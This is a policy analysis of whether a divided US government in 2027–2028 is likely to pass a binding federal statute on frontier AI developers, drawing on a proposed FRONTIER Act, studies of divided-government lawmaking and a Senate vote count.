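# Divided government and the odds of a binding federal frontier AI statute

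## What would count as a binding federal frontier AI statute, and who now has to agree to one?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies build them. In the United States, those companies answer to general law, a few state laws written with them in mind, and their own promises, but Congress has never passed a statute imposing safety duties on them as frontier developers. Whether it does so in 2027–2028, or under the government voters choose in November 2028, depends on what the law would contain and who holds the votes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029, so each party can block the other's bills.

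### Frontier models and frontier developers

"Most capable" is too vague for a law, so drafters use a numerical threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts an existing model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

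A frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or started to. The bill imposes more duties on larger companies. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A small laboratory that crossed the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, but would be exempt from the annual audit.

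Computing power is a rough proxy for capability. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which is odd because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. The analysis below would also apply to a statute with a different threshold, or one that defined frontier models by what they can do, because either would raise the same political question.

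### The test and its two strengths

A binding federal frontier AI statute is a law enacted by Congress that puts duties on developers of frontier models and subjects those who ignore them to a penalty or a government order. It counts whether it passes on its own or as two pages of the annual defense authorization. It also counts regardless of when the duties begin. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give large developers at least a year to publish their first safety framework, and a similar law signed in late 2028 would still count for 2027–2028.

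Laws that pass this test vary widely in strength. Disclosure duties require a developer to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits. Authority to halt gives the government legal power to block, suspend or shut down a model.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains both, and shows how much they differ. Its disclosure rules would require a large developer to publish and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to pay an outside auditor each year to check that it had done so. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Every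 frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers set in training that make the model work). Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and every further day would count as a new violation.

Section 8 of the bill goes much further, letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or even internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, lists the limits on this power. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order would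 carry fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the figure for a disclosure offense, and willful defiance would be a crime.

These two strengths of statute need separate odds because a member of Congress may support incident reports but oppose letting a Cabinet officer shut down a company's main product, and a committee may keep only the milder provision of a bill that contains both. Any law with authority to halt is also a binding statute, so such a law cannot be more likely than a binding statute of some kind, and it is probably much less likely.

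The FRONTIER Act would easily meet the test if Congress enacted the July text. It would be an Act of Congress that imposes duties on frontier developers, backs those duties with fines, and contains both strengths of law.

The bill would be harder to classify if Congress kept only its registration clause. Under that clause, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. The developer can meet the first requirement by submitting a form that lists only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. Although the clause resembles a licensing requirement, it gives officials no ground for refusing the statement because the model is dangerous.

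Such a law would narrowly pass the test as a disclosure duty. Its penalty of $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, is small for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI, but it still makes the duty binding. The law would not provide authority to halt, which, for estimating odds, means the power to stop a model because of what the model might do. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, and the court might order an unregistered developer to stop work, but that order would rest on missing paperwork, and the company could quickly end it by registering.

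### What falls outside

Much of what the news calls AI regulation is not a binding federal statute. Voluntary accords don't qualify because a company that breaks one can't be fined or ordered to comply. Executive orders don't qualify because Congress did not enact them, and a later president can revoke them. The order that Trump signed in 2026 fails for both reasons, since it is an executive order and the federal agency reviews of new frontier models that it set up are voluntary, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

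Chip export controls don't count, even though Congress can write them into statute with stiff penalties, because their duties fall on companies that sell hardware or rent it out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to put limits on chip sales to China into the year-end defense bill. Congress could therefore pass what the press calls an AI law before the new members arrive, without giving frontier developers any new safety duty.

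The definition used here excludes data-center rules, which concern buildings, electricity and taxes regardless of which model runs inside. It also excludes child-safety and deepfake laws, which govern particular services or content and apply to small chatbot companies as well as frontier developers. The National Law Review (2026), a legal news publication, gives children's online safety and chip export controls the best prospects among the measures a divided Congress might pass. Counting those measures would make the estimate much higher, but it would no longer be the probability of a frontier AI statute.

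Two other kinds of law come close but would not count on their own. A statute that only displaced state AI laws (preemption) would be federal and binding, but it would bind the states rather than developers. A pure liability law, such as Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would let people sue developers over certain harms, but it would be enforced only through private lawsuits after the harm occurred, with no penalty or government order.

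State laws don't count as a federal statute because Congress did not pass them. Some states already bind frontier developers, but no federal statute does. California's codified law, as reproduced on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office names that law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the state statutes the federal bill's preemption clause targets.

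### How a bill becomes law

A bill starts in one chamber, usually in committee. Committee members hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber, and many bills get no further. LegiScan's tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23, 2026. As of September, the record listed no later action. The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees, so it controls which bills move.

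The full House votes next, if the majority's leaders bring the bill to the floor, and a simple majority is enough to pass it. The bill then goes to the Senate, which has its own committees. Senators can keep debate open indefinitely, known as a filibuster, and ending debate on most bills requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, known as cloture. Even bills that Congress passes every year can stall in the Senate. According to The Rio Times' *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026), the defense authorization passed the House in July 2026 and then failed a Senate procedural vote to begin debate.

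After cloture, the Senate needs only a simple majority to pass the bill. Both chambers must approve the same text, so they negotiate any differences. The president can then sign the bill into law or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

Must-pass bills, such as the defense authorization and the yearly spending bills, go through the same process as other legislation. Sponsors of contested measures try to attach them to these bills because legislators and presidents are reluctant to kill a must-pass bill over a provision they dislike.

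### Who has to agree after November 2026

Political scientists call a government unified when one party holds the presidency, the House and the Senate, and divided when the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber. Democrats will have full control of Congress, but the government will be divided because the White House stays Republican. It was unified for the previous two years, when Trump had a Republican House and, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), a Senate majority of 53 to 47.

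Democrats took nine Republican seats in the Senate and will hold it by 56 to 44. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska made that result final, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). In the House, ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reported the Associated Press tally on November 22 as at least 258 Democratic seats to 173 Republican. The count had reached 259 to 173 by December 1. On December 3, a recount in southern Minnesota gave Democrats another seat, by 317 votes out of about 325,000. ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026) puts their new total at 260, with state certification due on December 8.

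That leaves two seats in Louisiana, where runoffs take place on December 12. Each runoff is between a Democrat and a Republican (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so the House will end up between 260–175 and 262–173.

With those numbers, Democrats can pass a frontier AI bill through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they are four votes short of cloture even if every Democrat agrees, and they are far from the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. A statute in 2027–2028 therefore needs some Republican senators, plus either Trump's acceptance or enough Republican votes to override him. Just before the election, Trump told a podcast, "I'll become Mr. Veto," but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals." Democrats can begin hearings, subpoenas and document requests without his signature as soon as they take over.

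The outgoing 119th Congress keeps its full powers until noon on January 3, 2027. Bills it has not passed by then die, as The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained* (2026) describes, and sponsors have to reintroduce them. That includes the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is already rewriting.

Members' terms change at noon on January 3, 2027, a Sunday, even if Congress first meets on another day. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Congress may choose a different meeting day by law, and that nine of the last fifteen Congresses began on a date other than January 3. Democratic Whip Katherine Clark's *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar* (2026) lists January 3 as the day House Democrats start work.

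| Congress | Term | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119th | January 3, 2025 to January 3, 2027 | Republican | Republican, 53–47 | Trump from January 20, 2025 |
| 120th | January 3, 2027 to January 3, 2029 | Democratic, 260–173 with two seats open | Democratic, 56–44 | Trump |
| 121st | January 3, 2029 to January 3, 2031 | All seats up in November 2028 | About a third of seats up in November 2028 | Trump until January 20, 2029, then the winner of the 2028 election |

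Trump will still hold the veto for the first seventeen days of the 121st Congress, so even a party that won the presidency and both chambers in 2028 would have to wait until January 20, 2029 to send a bill to its own president.

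## Does divided government reduce the number of major laws?

Divided government seems to reduce the number of major laws, but by less than most people expect. David Mayhew, the Yale political scientist who began the modern debate in 1991, found a difference of less than a tenth between unified and divided government. Most later researchers found a larger difference, up to about 30% for landmark laws. These averages are a poor guide to the odds of a particular frontier AI bill, because most of the bills that fail under divided government but would otherwise have passed are ones the president opposes.

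### Mayhew's count

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), Mayhew tested the then-common view that Washington gets little done when one party holds the White House and the other holds Congress. He listed the important laws passed from 1946 to 1990 and compared the totals for each two-year Congress.

He built the list in two sweeps. He first relied on people writing at the time, especially the year-end reviews of Congress in the New York Times and the Washington Post. He then read later books and articles by policy specialists and took the laws they treated as important in hindsight. He was looking for laws that were "innovative and consequential" (Edwards, Barrett and Peake, *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government*, 1997), and he left out routine spending acts and one-year extensions.

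The sweeps produced 267 laws. Steven Smith's *Book Review* (1992) calls the selection reasonable, although Smith suspected that journalists writing a year-end article will always find some minimum number of measures to list. This would make years with few major laws look more productive than they were, and so shrink any apparent gap between unified and divided government.

Edwards and colleagues reprint Mayhew's count of major laws for each Congress. Nine Congresses under unified government passed an average of 12.8 major laws each (115 in total), while thirteen under divided government passed an average of 11.7 (152 in total), a difference of about one law every two years.

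Mayhew thought some pressures to legislate stay constant whoever is in charge. Members who want reelection or higher office need laws they can take credit for, and congressional parties in the period he studied were loose enough for a president to win votes from the other party. Legislative output does vary with economic conditions, the public mood and how far a president is into his term, but these change on a different schedule from party control.

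Mayhew's numbers support the point about mood. From 1961 to 1976, which he treated as an activist period, the unified Congresses under Kennedy and Johnson averaged 16.5 important laws and the divided Congresses under Nixon and Ford averaged 18.5. In all the other years, unified Congresses averaged 9.8 and divided ones 8.7. Congresses in the activist period passed nearly twice as many important laws as the others, while the difference between unified and divided control was small and changed direction between the two groups of years.

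The result depends heavily on the four Congresses under Nixon and Ford, which passed 74 of the 152 laws counted under divided government. If the early 1970s were unusual, with a public that wanted new federal programs and a Republican president willing to sign them, the near-tie between divided and unified government may not hold in other periods.

Mayhew continued the list in *List of important enactments, 1991-2002* (2005) and later lists, including *List of important enactments, 2021-2022*. Political scientists Curry and Lee, in *Non-Party Government* (2019), cite his 2005 and 2011 work as showing that divided government did not hinder landmark laws under more recent presidents either.

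### Larger counts and stricter definitions

In *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94*, Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000) replaced Mayhew's single list with a ranking of all 17,663 public laws of the period in four classes of significance, then compared the classes over time. Congress passed about 30% fewer landmark laws during periods of divided government. Divided government made no substantive difference to the number of laws in the next class down, which were important but fell short of landmark status, and the number of trivial laws increased.

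The 30% drop holds when people at the time judged which laws were significant. Howell and colleagues argue that Mayhew missed it because he combined series that behave differently over time. Many critics had also objected to his second sweep, which relied on specialists writing years later, arguing that such specialists pay little attention to the politics of the moment.

A frontier AI statute could count as landmark legislation or fall short of it, depending on what it does. Every year-end review would mention a law that let the Commerce Department shut down a company's main product, but might not mention two pages of reporting duties inside a defense bill. If the pattern of 1945–94 still holds, the 30% reduction under divided government applies to a law with shutdown authority, while a modest disclosure law may see no reduction.

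*Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer, 2017) also finds an effect in a much longer series, covering significant acts from 1789 to 2010. Unified control was associated with one more significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four more in the twentieth. Four is well above Mayhew's gap of one, but Ansolabehere and his coauthors don't think party control explains the large historical swings in output. They point out that Nixon in 1969, with a Democratic Congress, was far more successful than McKinley in 1897 with a Republican one.

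### Degrees of division

All of these comparisons treat control as either unified or divided, which groups very different situations together. A president whose party has 52 senators still needs the opposition's help to end a filibuster. *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France* (Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues, 2012) therefore uses four categories. It measures a law's importance by the amount of coverage in the Congressional Quarterly Almanac, a yearly record of Congress's work. The table gives the paper's US averages for 1948 to 2006.

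| Type of control | What the president's party holds | Important laws per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly unified | The House and enough senators to end a filibuster | 17.0 |
| Weakly unified | Both chambers, but too few senators to end a filibuster | 10.6 |
| Weakly divided | One chamber | 5.9 |
| Strongly divided | Neither chamber | 12.0 |

Combining the four rows back into two gives an average of 12.7 important laws a year under unified government and 10.5 under divided government, about 17% fewer. In a simple comparison of averages, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but the paper's regression, which adjusts for the trend over time and the parties' ideological positions, finds a significant drop. Baumgartner and colleagues found no effect on the total number of laws.

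The 120th Congress will be strongly divided, since Trump's party will hold neither chamber. If one party won the presidency and both chambers in 2028 but had fewer than 60 senators, the next government would be weakly unified, and on these averages it would pass slightly fewer important laws than a strongly divided one. I would not put much weight on this surprising result. The strongly divided row includes the Nixon and Ford years, when many important laws passed, and the weakly divided row includes 1981 to 1986, when Mayhew's count was also low. Only six years, 1963 to 1966 and 1977 to 1978, qualify as strongly unified.

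Still, the table gives reason not to assume that a change of president in 2029 would lead to many more major laws. Only governments that can end a filibuster without the other party's votes have a large advantage, and those are very rare. The number of seats a party holds matters along with its formal control. *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* (Jones 2001) examines this interaction by studying polarization and seat shares together.

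### Counting the bills that failed

Smith's main objection to Mayhew was that a count of laws has no baseline. Ten major laws is a better record for a Congress with fifteen serious proposals before it than for one with forty. Mayhew had considered measuring the agenda but gave up on it. Smith thought he gave up too easily, because the same year-end reviews that list the major laws passed often list the bills that failed.

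Edwards and colleagues read the Congressional Quarterly Almanac for 1947 to 1992 and found more than 2,000 failed bills that merited closer review. They kept a bill if it would have been important had it passed and if either a committee or subcommittee had held hearings on it or a real policy dispute had prevented hearings. That left 638 bills. The president had taken a position on 519 of them, and the researchers compared those 519 with the laws on Mayhew's list.

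Party control changed how often presidents opposed important bills, but it barely changed what happened to a bill once the president had taken a side. Presidents opposed 37% of the important bills before Congress under divided government and 12% under unified government. They blocked 94% of the bills they opposed under divided government and 92% under unified. Bills they supported failed 52% of the time under divided government and 54% under unified.

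In their regression, divided government added 6.7 failures per Congress among bills the president opposed and had no significant effect on bills he supported. For all important bills together, the odds of failure rose from 1.7 to 1 under unified government to about 2.5 to 1 under divided government. They describe this as a 45% increase, which is correct for odds but makes the effect sound larger than it is. These odds mean that the chance of passing fell from 37% to about 29%. That is a drop of a bit over a fifth, not far from the 30% drop in landmark laws that Howell and colleagues found using a different method.

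The study's coding of the president's position has a weakness, because it counts him as a supporter of any bill he signed into law. A president who fought a bill for a year and then accepted a compromise is recorded as having supported it. Under this coding, a bill could pass against his opposition only if Congress overrode his veto, so the 94% blocking rate mostly reflects how rare overrides are. It doesn't show how often presidents sign bills they first objected to. That may be the most important thing to know for 2027–2028, since Trump promised both vetoes and deals in the same interview.

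In other respects, the sample is a good match for the coming Congress. Nearly all of its cases of divided government paired a Republican president with Democratic majorities, although Republicans held the Senate from 1981 to 1986. Republican presidents facing Democratic majorities won 49% of the important bills they supported, compared with 44% for Democratic presidents whose own party controlled Congress. One possible reason, Edwards and colleagues suggest, is that a Democratic majority that wants government to act may accept a version of a bill that a Republican president will sign rather than pass nothing. Democrats who want AI rules in 2027 could face the same choice.

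In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, took up the dispute between Mayhew and his critics using a baseline of issues rather than bills. She drew the issues from the New York Times's unsigned editorials. Brookings' *3 Charts that Capture the Rise in Congressional Gridlock* explains that an issue went on the list whether the newspaper favored or opposed action. Binder then used news coverage and congressional documents to determine whether Congress and the president had acted on each issue. Her measure of gridlock is the share of issues on which they had not.

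Gridlock on the most salient issues, those with four or more editorials in a Congress, rose over the half-century to 2012 and ended at 75%, according to Brookings' summary of Binder's *Polarized We Govern?*. That figure is a poor guide to 2027, when Democrats will hold both chambers. It describes the end of her series, when Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, and Binder has called the need for two chambers to agree perhaps the most critical structural cause of gridlock. In an earlier article, *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999), she also emphasized the spread of opinion within parties and between the chambers. As Baumgartner and colleagues summarize that study, divided government made Congress less likely to address the main issues of the day, but it was one cause among several.

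In 1998, Gregory Thorson narrowed the question to partisan legislation from 1947 to 1990. Baumgartner and colleagues cite him and Binder for the argument that splits within a party should matter as much as divided control. Those splits affect a frontier AI bill because some Democrats may resist a strict one, so even with 56 senators the party could have fewer than 56 votes for it.

### Why the answers differ

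Legislative scholars still disagreed about how well Congress works when Binder surveyed the field in *The Dysfunctional Congress* (2015). Much of the disagreement over divided government arises because scholars measure different things.

The measured effect of divided government depends heavily on which laws are counted. Congress has to renew farm programs and fund the government whoever is in charge, so party control has little effect on a count of all laws. Counting only landmark laws excludes that routine work and shows a bigger drop under divided government. Including laws whose importance became clear decades later may make the drop harder to detect.

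Counting failed bills as well as laws can reverse a comparison between two Congresses. In 1973–1974, with Nixon and then Ford facing Democratic majorities, Congress passed 22 laws on Mayhew's list. In 1967–1968, under Johnson and his own party, it passed 16. But Edwards and colleagues counted 32 important bills that failed in 1973–1974 and only 13 in 1967–1968, so the Nixon–Ford Congress passed 41% of its important bills and Johnson's passed 55%. The number of laws is the better measure of how much government gets done, but the percentage is more useful to someone trying to pass a bill.

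The result also depends on the period studied, because a postwar sample contains only a couple of dozen Congresses and a few very productive ones can move the average. Mayhew's explanation also relied partly on weak party cohesion. But Curry and Lee describe today's congressional parties as more cohesive than at any point in the modern era, so a president facing an opposition majority should win fewer votes from that party than Nixon did.

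Neither method accounts well for delay. James Sundquist, one of Mayhew's early critics, asked whether the Clean Air Act of 1990 should count as a success when it followed a thirteen-year impasse, most of it under divided government. Mayhew's list counts it as one law, just as it would if Congress had passed it promptly. Delay matters for a forecast with a deadline, because an AI statute that slips from 2028 to 2029 would be a failure for the 120th Congress even if its text didn't change.

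Dilution is also hard to detect by counting laws. Smith pointed to vetoes as evidence that divided control affects what laws contain. Between 1961 and 1988, presidents issued an average of 22.9 vetoes per Congress under divided government and 13.7 under unified government. Many of those vetoes concerned minor bills, but they suggest that Congress and the president were further apart under divided government. A majority that expects a veto has a reason to weaken its bill beforehand. An AI bill that lost its authority to halt in this way would still count as a binding statute.

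### How majority parties get bills enacted

Control of both chambers lets Democrats set the agenda in 2027, but majorities often fail to enact their own priorities. Curry and Lee identified 254 majority-party priorities from 1985 to 2016, using the opening speeches of the House Speaker and the Senate majority leader and the bills given the low numbers that each chamber reserves for its leaders. The majority got none of what it wanted on 49% of these priorities, most of it on 20%, and some of it on the rest.

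*Congress as Problem Solver* (2026) extends the record to 2024, making it the best evidence on Congresses after 2010. Of its 312 agenda items, 152 led to a new law, again about half. Majorities achieved only 14% of those successes without significant support from the minority party. In more than half, the majority began with a strong partisan proposal and then backed down on the contentious parts to win minority votes. In another third, it sought broad support from the start.

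Curry and Lee estimate that a president whose party controls both chambers can expect only one or two important laws without any minority support. Their examples include the tax cuts under George W. Bush and Trump, the Affordable Care Act and stimulus under Obama, and Biden's Covid relief law. Nearly all of these laws dealt mainly with taxes, spending or health coverage. A party with unified control in 2029 would probably have many higher priorities than AI rules for its one or two partisan laws.

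Even under unified government, ordinary legislation draws support from both parties. On laws enacted from 1973 to 2016, an average of 69% of the Senate minority voted in favor under unified government, and 80% did under divided government. Curry and Lee also found that most of the Senate minority voted against 26% of new laws under unified government and 12% under divided government. In the House, the figures were 19% and 16%, a gap that could easily be chance.

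These votes cover only bills that became law. Bills with support from one party mostly fail, so the ones that pass naturally look bipartisan. The figures show that minority support is nearly required, but they don't show that it is easy to get.

Curry and Lee found only ten agenda items from 1985 to 2016 on which the majority party got most of what it wanted while most of the other party, including all its top leaders, opposed the law. Nine came under unified government, and the tenth was a set of budget rules that did not need the president's signature.

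Failure rates in their data were highest in the 2010s, partly because of fights among Republicans. Binder's *Why Congress's 2023 was so dismal* (Good Authority, 2023) counts only 30 laws by late December of that year, the fewest in any year since at least the start of the Nixon administration. Republicans held the House that year, and Democrats held the Senate and the White House. Binder warns that such totals mislead because Congress now packs many small measures into a few enormous bills.

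The year is also a weak precedent for 2027. Binder puts much of the blame on a House majority so narrow and divided that its leaders needed Democratic votes to pass major bills. House Democrats will have at least 260 seats, 42 more than they need, and won't have to bargain with a Republican Senate. They will face obstacles after the House passes a bill.

An early sign of a frontier AI bill's chances will come in January 2027, when Democratic leaders may mention it in their opening speeches or give it one of the reserved numbers, usually H.R. 1 to 10 in the House and S. 1 to 5 in the Senate. About half the items singled out in these ways have led to some law. I think that rate is optimistic for a binding statute, because Curry and Lee count any new law on the subject, even one in which the majority gave up most of what it wanted. They might count a law that created a research program but imposed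 no duties on developers as a success, though it would not be a binding statute as this report uses the term.

### From a count of laws to the chance of one bill

Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier AI bill would have a 20% chance of becoming law under unified government. If the 30% drop in landmark laws applied evenly to every bill, its chance under divided government would be 14% (0.20 × 0.70).

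The number of laws depends on how many bills Congress seriously attempts as well as how many of them pass, so a 30% fall in the number of laws need not mean a 30% fall in each bill's chance. The tables in Edwards and colleagues add up to about 31 important bills per Congress under unified government, of which 41% passed, and 37 under divided government, of which 31% passed. Divided Congresses in these years attempted more bills, so they passed only 11% fewer laws per Congress even though their success rate was 24% lower.

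Lowering every bill's odds equally also gives the wrong odds for nearly every individual bill. Under divided government, bills the president supported passed about 48% of the time and bills he opposed about 6%, a ratio of eight to one. The table below applies that ratio to the example. It keeps the odds for supported bills and for opposed bills the same under both forms of government, and changes only the share of bills the president opposes, from 12% under unified government to 37% under divided government.

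| | If the president supports the bill | If the president opposes it | Average across such bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified government | 22% | 3% | 20% |
| Divided government | 22% | 3% | 15% |
| Divided government, with an even 30% drop | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The averages in the last two rows are nearly equal, but they fit almost no real bill. The 14% figure is about five times too high for a bill the president is determined to veto and more than a third too low for one he is willing to sign.

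Divided government should barely reduce the chances of a bill that both parties want, because its supporters already needed votes from the other party under unified government. The similar failure rates for bills presidents supported, 52% and 54%, are consistent with this. But two parties can agree that AI developers should report serious incidents and still fail to pass a bill because they disagree about what should happen to state rules.

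Divided government could reduce the odds of passing a bill that only Democrats want almost to zero. Under unified Democratic government, the bill might become one of the one or two partisan laws a president gets, if Senate rules allow it. With Trump in office, it would need enough Republican votes to override his veto, which would make it a bipartisan bill.

The 48% success rate for bills the president supported is too high to use directly, because Edwards and colleagues included only bills that had already drawn hearings or a serious policy fight. The FRONTIER Act had not moved beyond committee referral by September 2026. Using the rate also means treating the president's position as fixed, although Democrats could change his position by changing the bill. A forecast for 2027–2028 therefore has to start with the versions of a frontier AI law that Trump might sign, then estimate how likely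 Congress is to pass one.

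## What do the filibuster and the veto require, vote by vote?

If every Democrat votes yes, a frontier AI bill that Trump accepts needs four Republican votes in the Senate. Overriding his veto takes 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 House Republicans. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster on their own, but that would help only a bill Trump would accept.

### The pivotal politics model

Stanford political scientist Keith Krehbiel developed the standard model of these thresholds in the 1990s. In *Pivotal Politics*, he argues that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

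The model places legislators on a line by the policy they want. For frontier AI, senator 1 would want the strictest rules and senator 100 the loosest. A bill that adds rules gains votes from the strict end first, so the 60th senator (the cloture pivot) decides whether it survives a filibuster, and the 67th (the veto pivot) decides whether it survives a veto.

The lawmakers then act in a fixed order, which Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out in four steps:

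1. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves existing policy alone.
2. The cloture pivot decides whether to let the bill come to a vote.
3. The president signs or vetoes it.
4. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds.

Everyone can foresee the later steps, so the median legislator proposes only what can get through them.

At each step, lawmakers choose the bill or existing policy, whichever is closer to what they want. Suppose 0 stands for current federal law, which puts no safety duties on frontier developers, and 10 for the strictest bill anyone wants. A senator who wants a 3 would vote for a 5, because 5 is two points from 3 and current law is three points away. At 6 the distances are equal, and above 6 the senator prefers current law. In general, if existing policy is at *q*, a senator who wants *x* accepts a stricter bill up to 2*x* − *q*. Here *q* is zero, so the limit is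 twice what the senator wants.

In an invented example that leaves out the House, the median senator wants a 7, the 60th senator a 3, the 67th senator a 1, and the president a 0.5. A filibuster would stop anything above 6. The president would veto anything above 1, but Congress could override his veto of a bill up to 2. The strictest law that can pass is therefore a 2, although most senators want a much stricter one.

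The same reasoning identifies the existing policies that no bill can move, a range that *Revolving Gridlock*, by David Brady and Craig Volden, calls the gridlock region. When the president is at the conservative end of the line, the region runs from the 41st senator to the 67th. At least 41 senators would filibuster a bill that moved a policy in this region to the right, and at least 34 would sustain a veto of one that moved it to the left.

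Brady and Volden's main example is the minimum wage. A 1977 law raised it in steps to $3.35 an hour by 1981. Under Reagan, there were enough liberal senators to block a cut but too few to override a veto of an increase. Inflation kept reducing what the wage could buy, and in September 1988 a motion to end a filibuster of a higher wage won 53 votes, seven short of the 60 needed. Congress raised the wage only after inflation had pushed its value outside the gridlock region, under another Republican president.

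Federal AI policy could drift in a similar way. A law that imposes no duties on developers has different consequences once their models can do more damage, so members who were content with it in 2026 may not be in 2028, even if their general views haven't changed.

The model also helps explain why researchers find only a modest difference between unified and divided government. Krehbiel (1996) concluded in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* that supermajority rules cause gridlock under both. Those rules also help explain why so many of the laws Curry and Lee studied passed with votes from both parties.

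### What the model leaves out

Magazinnik lists four assumptions that, if false, might make the model wrong: members can freely amend bills on the floor, parties don't matter, everyone's views can be placed on a single line, and interest groups and favors for home districts play no part.

The usual objection to the model comes from the rival theory of Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, in which the majority party's leaders keep a bill off the floor if most of their own members dislike it. In 2027, Trump and 60 senators might accept a weak federal law that displaced stricter state laws, yet Democratic leaders could refuse to schedule it. The model would predict a law in that case, but the rival theory would not.

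Chiou and Rothenberg (2003), in *When Pivotal Politics Meets Partisan Politics*, responded by modeling preferences, institutions and parties together. The theories are hard to tell apart with data because researchers usually infer what legislators want from recorded votes, and party leaders help decide which votes take place.

Party pressure also affects how minority senators vote. The New Republic, a liberal magazine, argued after the election that three Republican senators might vote to end debate on a Democratic priority, but the fourth would face a well-funded primary challenger. In Krehbiel's model, casting the 60th vote is no riskier for a senator than casting the 57th. In practice it may be much riskier, since party activists can blame that senator for the law. But the magazine was arguing for abolishing the filibuster, and its examples were Medicaid, health insurance subsidies and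 the minimum wage. A Republican would find it easier to defend voting for an AI bill sponsored by other Republicans.

Placing senators on a single line also fits frontier AI poorly, because bills differ in what they do to state law as well as in how strict they are. One senator who would accept incident reporting may insist that the bill preempt state law, while another may refuse any bill that does. Two equally strict bills could therefore depend on different senators for the 60th vote.

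The president's position is the least certain part of the model. Nyhan (2010) assumed that the president sits near one end of the line when applying the model to an earlier filibuster dispute. Brady and Volden allow for a president closer to the center than the veto pivot, in which case a bill has to satisfy him rather than two-thirds of Congress. If Trump is more open to AI rules than the 11th most willing Republican senator, supporters would do better to negotiate with the White House than to try to build a veto-proof majority.

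### The count in the 120th Congress

The table assumes that all members vote and that Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and 260 to 262 House seats.

| Vote | Yes votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | Republicans needed if 5% of Democrats vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| House override | 290 | 28 to 30 | 41 to 43 |
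| Senate override | 67 | 11 | 14 |

In the last column, 5% of Democrats means three senators and 13 representatives. Defections of that size are quite possible. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) quotes Gregory Wawro, a Columbia political scientist, as saying that not every Democrat will "vote in lockstep." The New Republic already raises the number of Republicans needed for cloture from four to five in case John Fetterman of Pennsylvania breaks with his party.

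An override would be harder in the Senate than in the House. Supporters would need votes from a quarter of the 44 Senate Republicans, compared with about a sixth of House Republicans.

Absences can lower the number of votes needed for a veto override but not for cloture. Cloture takes three-fifths of all sworn senators, so a Republican who stays home has the same effect as one who votes no. An override takes two-thirds of those voting. If five Republican senators skipped the vote, leaving 95, the threshold would fall from 67 to 64, and an override would need eight Republican votes instead of 11. A senator who doesn't want to defy Trump openly can therefore help an override by staying away.

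Cloture also takes time. Opponents can filibuster the motion to take up a bill and then the bill itself, and after each successful cloture vote the rules allow up to 30 more hours of debate. The New Republic reports that senators filed 44 cloture motions in 1973–1974 and 266 in 2023–2024. These figures overstate the growth in obstruction of bills, because many recent motions concerned nominees, who now need only a simple majority. Even so, Senate leaders have limited floor time and may not spend a week of it on an AI bill that has only 58 votes.

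### How often overrides succeed

According to Congress's published tallies, presidents from Washington to Biden vetoed and returned about 1,530 bills. Congress overrode 112 of those vetoes, or about 7%.

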